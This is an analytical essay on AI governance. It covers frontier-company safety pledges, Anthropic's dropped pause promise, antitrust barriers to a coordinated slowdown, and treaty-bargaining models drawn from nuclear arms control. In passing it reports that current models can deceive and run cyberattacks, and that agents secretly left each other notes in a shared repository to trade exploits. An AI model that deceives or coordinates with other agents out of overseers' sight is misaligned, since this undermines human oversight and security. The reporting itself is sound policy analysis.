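AI companies could promise restraint without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Only about ten of them train frontier models, and they have already signed several safety commitments, sometimes within weeks. But they can usually rewrite or abandon these commitments without penalty, and hardly any cover both American and Chinese firms.

### What a company can sign

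Companies cannot join treaties, and a company's deal with a government is not a treaty. In 1952 Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. The court ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

Contracts can bind companies. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions that committed them to factory inspections. The unions later took two brands to arbitration, and one settled for $2.3 million. AI firms could sign a similar contract on testing or training, with an arbitrator to settle disputes, but so far they have preferred public pledges, which have no legal force of their own.

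A pledge can have some legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can sue a company whose public promises deceive its customers. A company can reduce that risk by announcing that it has changed its policy. A code of practice can be stronger than a pledge because, although companies choose whether to sign it, a regulator may use it to judge whether they are meeting a legal duty.

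A state is generally not responsible for a private company's actions unless it instructed or controlled the company, though the state may be at fault for failing to prevent harm. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero suggest as a model for AI, makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could have taken its complaint about the Medicare portal to the US government, regardless of what OpenAI had signed.

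### From Seoul to the White House

Britain and South Korea obtained the broadest company pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, though neither country hosts a leading frontier firm. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including all five American firms usually counted as frontier companies and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework setting out how it measures severe risks and the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold.

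The signatories did not agree on a common definition of the thresholds, as Tech Monitor noted, so each company decides for itself when its promise to stop applies. They agreed to take advice from outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but gave nobody the power to inspect them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the list had grown to 20 organisations by February 2025, including two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

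Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by 2025, none of them from a Chinese company, against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not specified what level of capability would make them pause development, although the central promise companies made at Seoul depends on it. The scores cover only the written frameworks and don't measure whether companies followed them.

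In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against eight promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies got zero. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, so some of the low scores could reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

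In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and research frontier safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the text closely resembled the Seoul commitments.

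In late 2025, a panel of experts graded the safety practices of eight American and Chinese companies for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, each with a C+. The Chinese firms Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did the American firms Meta and xAI. The panel was not checking compliance with any particular pledge, but its grades suggest that how careful a firm is does not depend simply on its country.

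The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by law. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to assess severe risks, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

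OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the list that the Commission published in August 2025.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Several people at the meeting with Trump did not sign, including the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer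 AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits companies to fix any problems their auditors find, but it is weaker than the Seoul pledge in that it sets no level of danger at which they must stop training. No compliance score is available yet.

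The table shows how many of the five American and five Chinese frontier companies named at the outset signed each commitment.

| Commitment | American firms | Chinese firms | Who checks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 5 | 1 (Zhipu) | No common inspector | None |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 0 | At least 2 (Alibaba and DeepSeek) | An industry alliance at most | None |
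| EU code, July 2025 | 4, one of them in part | 0 on the first list | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 5 | 0 | An auditor each firm chooses | None |

The Seoul list therefore appears to be the only major safety commitment with frontier firms from both countries, though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi are not on it.

### How competition weakens a promise

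In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The policy had already contained a milder exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy in 2025.

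One reasonable argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone loses its customers and makes nobody much safer if a rival will release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. But if every firm agreed to pause only when it was well ahead, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can lead, and in a close race none would. In October 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on the Artificial Analysis index.

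A promise to pause if the other leading firms do would avoid this problem, because no firm would have to stop alone. It would work best with few firms, since each has to know what all the others are doing. It would also need a shared definition of danger, and the Seoul signatories did not agree on one. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

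Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and governments would say in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. A company could also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. The scheme would not require a treaty, but a public authority would have to run the registry and decide when a company had failed to act.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

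Several leading firms began calling for joint restraint in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Chinese firms would therefore have no part in the second step, and coordination with China would be left to governments.

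Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful, because current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how to prevent both.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within hours to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man endorsed the whole plan.

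Embedded evaluators would make a joint pause more believable, because they could see models and training runs that a company has not announced. Anthropic has started working with some. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. If so, the $200 million a year is several times what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends on verification worldwide. A contract that large would also give the evaluator a reason not to upset its client.

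The firms went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If that development now takes four months, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to seven months, or less if researchers used the wait to prepare.

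On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Ya Libnan also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

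Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic therefore slowed down even though it had dropped its promise to pause and its rivals were close behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a six-week delay put little of the American lead at risk.

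Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His company had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and the new shareholders may be less patient with delays that competitors do not match.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Competition law treats small groups of firms with suspicion because they can cooperate easily, which is the same reason Olson was hopeful about them. America's Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal. A company can legally delay its own model, as Anthropic did, even if it does so because it expects others to follow. But if five companies agree on the delay, they may be breaking the law.

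Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within days of Amodei's September essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes as a potential harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs may find their case hard to prove, because companies can publicly support an idea without agreeing to carry it out.

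AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Several current and former officials say companies can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, and that companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. This would probably cover warnings about an escaped agent or a new way around safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases,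 which a joint slowdown would require.

### Who is left out

A pact among the leading AI firms could also protect them from future competitors. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. An audit programme costing $200 million a year would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but twice the revenue of one with $100 million. The political commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to entrusting the remedy to the head of the leading company.

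The US government's voluntary testing scheme shows how the choice of signatories can affect the market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the largest companies accepted the scheme at the White House in August, and that only a handful were present to discuss it. Smaller developers would escape the 30-day review but worry that customers will prefer models the government has approved. The scheme also appears to leave out open-weight models, which would exempt the Chinese releases that concern Washington most. Exempting small firms has a similar drawback if they publish their models' weights.

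Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have a further reason to stay out, since they would gain little by joining a pact designed to keep them behind. Amodei wants American companies to slow down while their government uses chip controls to widen the lead over China. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times as calling this an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

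The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism using a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up. The follower's fear of a catastrophe prevents this, not a shortage of chips. The article criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

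If the criticism is right, firms are valuable signatories because they have the best evidence of what goes wrong. At a conference in August, OpenAI's researchers described how agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving each other notes in a shared software repository, then used it to exchange partial exploits and divide up the work. Chinese developers could check their own systems for the same behaviour within days of such a report, while an incident channel between governments might be slower and omit the technical detail.

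Firms can also act faster than legislatures. The White House accord came only 17 days after Amodei's September essay. But it came quickly partly because most signatories already had, or had promised, the controls it called for.

A direct agreement between American and Chinese firms on the pace of AI development would face legal obstacles in both countries. The Sherman Act can apply to foreign companies when an agreement affects American customers. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows some exceptions in the public interest. American export controls could also prevent the firms from exchanging the technical details needed to verify each other's compliance. Anthropic and DeepSeek, for example, would therefore probably need permission from both governments before they could safely agree to slow down.

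## How bargaining changes as more parties join

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would probably have to bring in other governments eventually, because other countries make the chips and some may build frontier models. Nuclear diplomacy is already changing in a similar way. The United States wants China to accept the kind of limits it used to negotiate with Russia alone, but the formula that worked for two countries does not work for three.

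### Equal limits for three nuclear powers

Suppose two rivals agree to have 1,000 warheads each. If a third rival joins on the same terms, each country still has 1,000 but now faces 2,000. If it takes two warheads to destroy one, a single rival could destroy 500 of a country's warheads by firing everything it has, and two rivals attacking together could in theory destroy all 1,000. In practice, submarines at sea would probably survive, so a country may be safe without matching its rivals' combined total.

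A higher ceiling would not solve this, because it would apply to the rivals too. Suppose each of n countries insists on having at least a fraction f of what all the others have together. If the total is T and one country has a, it requires a ≥ f(T − a). Adding up this condition for all n countries gives T ≥ f(n − 1)T, so

f ≤ 1 / (n − 1)

If two countries each demand as much as the other has, both can get it. But three countries cannot all get more than half of what the other two have together, and ten cannot all get more than a ninth of what the other nine have together.

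A limit on the number of AI chips in each country would raise the same difficulty, because two allies could pool their chips. Limiting the size of each training run would avoid this difficulty, because two runs within the limit don't add up to one larger model.

The three nuclear arsenals are also very unequal, which is why China has refused to negotiate. A freeze would hold China to about 600 warheads, 15 percent of the roughly 4,000 that the United States and Russia each have. An equal ceiling of 4,000 would let China expand its arsenal almost sevenfold, and a ceiling of 600 would make the United States and Russia give up 85 percent of theirs.

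China also has a reason to wait. *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, says China's arsenal has been growing by about 100 warheads a year. The longer China waits, the better its position would be under a freeze.

President Trump told Fox News in November that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). After that cut, the United States would still have more than three times as many warheads as China, but Trump called the cut "a hard thing to do".

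Limiting launchers instead of warheads might be easier. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it loads all its launchers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* therefore suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily observe that limit. China would be formally equal and give up nothing it has now. But a launcher can carry several warheads, as the superpowers found after SALT I, and a voluntary limit without inspections would not show how many.

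### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had held talks together. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The rest covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The declaration limits no weapons, gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention AI.

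The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had said a commitment to dialogue, with clear orders to begin, would be a significant outcome. The summit produced the commitment, but the declaration contains no such orders.

The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That could be a change of policy, or he may just have been a tactful host. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on the condition, and that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers.

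A dispute between any two of the three could interrupt the new dialogue. China dropped its nuclear talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off its own talks with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

Adding a country is easier when it already has agreements with some of the others. The United States and Russia warn each other before certain missile launches, and so do China and Russia. A three-way agreement would mainly have to add warnings between the United States and China. China has resisted a formal commitment, but it voluntarily warned the United States of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

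One new member can also lead to demands for more. Russia has previously wanted any wider talks to include Britain and France, which are American allies. Both are reluctant, mainly because their nuclear arsenals are small, an argument China also makes about its own. China could similarly ask for India to be included, and India could ask for Pakistan.

### Why a country may prefer to stay outside

Outsiders can gain more from an agreement than its members do, as in Barrett's model. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) models states that each choose their level of an activity that harms the others, such as polluting. A simplified version with three identical states shows what it would take to get the outsider to join.

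Each of the three states wants its own level of the activity to be 10 and the others' levels to be 0. Its loss from each state's level, including its own, is the square of the difference between that level and the one it wants. Without a deal, all three choose 10, so each loses 100 from each of the other two. If two states agree to minimise their combined loss, both cut their level to 5. If all three agree, each cuts its level to 3.3.

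| | Loss to each of the first two states | Loss to the third state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 200 | 200 |
| Only the first two restrain themselves | 150 | 50 |
| All three restrain themselves | 67 | 67 |

The third state does best by staying out while the others restrain themselves. If it joined, it would lose 17 more, but each of the others would lose 83 less, so they could pay it to join. Any payment between 17 and 167 would leave all three better off than if it stayed out, and this wide range gives the third state a reason to hold out for more.

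After the Soviet Union broke up, the START I treaty could not take effect until Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Ukraine delayed, and in 1994 it obtained American aid, fuel for its reactors, and assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain that they would respect its borders. The treaty took effect that December, more than three years after the superpowers had signed it. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, which may lead the next country in Ukraine's position to ask for stronger guarantees.

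Several hold-outs can make a deal unaffordable. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 from an agreement that all of them must sign. If one demands a payment of 30 to sign, the other nine can pay about 3 each and still benefit. If three demand 30 each, the other seven would have to pay about 13 each, so they would rather have no deal.

States can simplify large negotiations by forming blocs. Grouping ten states into three blocs reduces the number of negotiating pairs from 45 to three. However, each bloc has to agree on its own position first and may have to renegotiate it after every concession. Blocs also make voting harder to accept. If China and the NATO members signed an AI agreement, China would have one vote against 32 in any dispute between the two sides, so it would probably insist on a veto.

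### Starting with a committed few

Adding members can also weaken an agreement's terms. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can reduce this problem by founding an agreement with the most committed members and admitting others in order of their willingness to cooperate. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

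Gilligan explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states that have to adopt a single limit. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. If all eleven decide by simple majority, they adopt the limit state 6 prefers. If states 1 to 5 start alone, they choose the limit state 3 prefers.

Now suppose that any later change needs the votes of two-thirds of the members. As states 6, 7 and 8 join one at a time, the members who want a looser limit stay one vote short. Once state 9 joins, they have enough votes only if state 4 votes with them, and state 4 will not accept a limit as loose as the one state 5 prefers. After all eleven have joined, the limit is still stricter than state 5 would like. The founders get wide membership and keep most of what they agreed at the start.

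This works only if less willing states want to join the organisation even though they consider its rules too strict. Countries accept the European Union's existing rules because they want access to its market. An AI agreement would have to offer something similarly valuable.

Gilligan objects that broader membership weakens an agreement's terms only if every member must adopt the same policy. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave countries different emission limits, so a reluctant country could accept a mild limit without loosening anyone else's. In the simplified model, members even restrain themselves more as the group grows, because each member's restraint benefits more partners, who restrain themselves in return. Each member would cut its level from 10 to 5 in a group of two, to 2 in a group of five, and to 1 in a group of ten.

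Some successful agreements started with many members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect with 29 states and the European Community as members. Together they accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the chemicals the protocol first limited. The founders of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries, including India.

MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP sets a single limit for everyone, so the argument for a committed core applies to it. If three essential countries wanted limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the third could refuse anything lower than 10²⁶, and the agreed limit might be a hundred times higher than the first wanted. Separate limits for each country would avoid that, but they would also write any country's inferiority into the agreement, which China refuses to accept for nuclear weapons.

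### How an AI agreement could grow

MIRI's draft lets countries join without giving them a say in every decision. Scher and colleagues expect the two-member Executive Council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

Each new member would make the council less flexible if it kept deciding by consensus. If each member had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking a necessary change, a council of two would pass the change 81 percent of the time, a council of three 73 percent, a council of five 59 percent and a council of ten 35 percent.

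Countries that refused to join would face visa bans and export controls on AI chips and the equipment and materials for making them. The coalition would hold sanctions and force in reserve. Members would get security benefits and access to the coalition's computing clusters. In return, they would have to use a monitored facility to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025).

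Instead of paying a state to join, the coalition can deny chips to states that stay out. In the three-state example, joining leaves the third state worse off by 17, so it would join without payment if losing access to chips would hurt it by more than that. The threat is weakest against states that make their own chips or already have enough, which are also the states the coalition most needs.

An agreement can also discourage free-riding by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. In the example, the first two states could agree to restrain themselves only if the third does. The third would then lose 67 if it joined and 200 if it refused, so it would join. But if it did refuse, the first two would be better off going ahead without it, since each would lose 150 instead of 200. If the third state expects them to do that, it can still refuse.

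The conditions a treaty sets for taking effect affect how easily a few countries can block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later, several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so. The Montreal Protocol required only 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol used a similar rule, but after the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not reach the required share of emissions without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

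An AI agreement could take effect once it had been ratified by the United States, China and countries together holding, say, 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. Most smaller countries would then have little power to delay it, since others could make up the total, but the United States and China could each still block it.

A coalition of middle powers could also start an agreement without the United States and China, but it would risk leaving out the countries whose restraint matters most. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has wider support, with more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined. In 2025 five European members decided to leave it because they feared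 Russia.

Middle powers have more leverage over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that chip makers need. These three countries could refuse to supply any country that exceeded a limit on AI development. But their industries would lose major customers, and the United States and China could retaliate. The United States could, for example, block exports of the light sources that the Dutch company ASML gets from its American subsidiary for its most advanced machines. Together, the three could probably delay frontier development or press for talks, but they would struggle to enforce a limit against the United States and China at once.

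### How countries would leave or end the limits

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit can end. Finke examined eight international agreements, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their provisions for ending limits mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

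Under one proposal, the NATO countries and China would sign an agreement to cap training compute, with some less capable countries still outside it. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

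Finke does not recommend specific conditions, because the most accurate ones are hard to check. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with it about which risks mattered. A fixed date is easy to check but isn't tied to safety, and companies that expected the cap to expire could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models.

The plan also gives reluctant members power when the five years end, because the cap expires unless every member agrees to extend it. If each of 33 members were 98 percent likely to approve an extension, the chance that all of them would approve is only 51 percent. With two such members, it would be 96 percent. If the cap instead continued until everyone agreed to relax it, the most cautious member would have that power. Finke suggests that agreement from a chosen subset of members could be enough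 to move to the next phase.

He would also let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to build their own. New START required three months' notice, START six, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

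If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Wider membership could therefore make an agreement harder to leave and harder to undermine. The clause might not make much practical difference, though, because in the scenario he assumes, members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The rules should also specify what happens to the remaining members when one leaves. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one country's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all five, but the Paris Agreement continued after the United States withdrew. An AI cap could also survive the loss of a minor member, but probably not the loss of the United States or China.

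### When another member is worth having

A new member helps if its absence would leave a serious gap in the agreement, and does harm if it mainly adds another veto. Suppose an agreement between two founders works in a given year only if its members pass the changes it needs and a third country does not undermine it. Each founder has a 10 percent chance of blocking a change, and the third country would have the same chance if it joined with a veto.

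The table shows how often the agreement works, comparing two countries. The first could easily host forbidden training, and has a 20 percent chance of undermining the agreement if it stays outside and a 5 percent chance if it joins. The second has little AI capacity, so its chances are 5 percent outside and 1 percent as a member.

| Country | Stays outside | Joins with a veto | Joins without a veto |
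| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could easily host forbidden training | 65% | 69% | 77% |
| Has little AI capacity | 77% | 72% | 80% |

Both countries are worth admitting without a veto. If the more capable country refuses to join without one, the founders should give it a veto rather than leave it out. They should not do the same for the less capable country, because the harm from its veto would outweigh the benefit of its membership.

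South Korea might be worth giving a veto, because it makes memory for AI chips and has its own AI programme. Most countries have neither, so the founders would have little reason to give them a veto. But giving vetoes only to the countries that could do the most damage would reward them for being dangerous, and would give any government that wanted a seat on the council a reason to build up its AI programme before joining.
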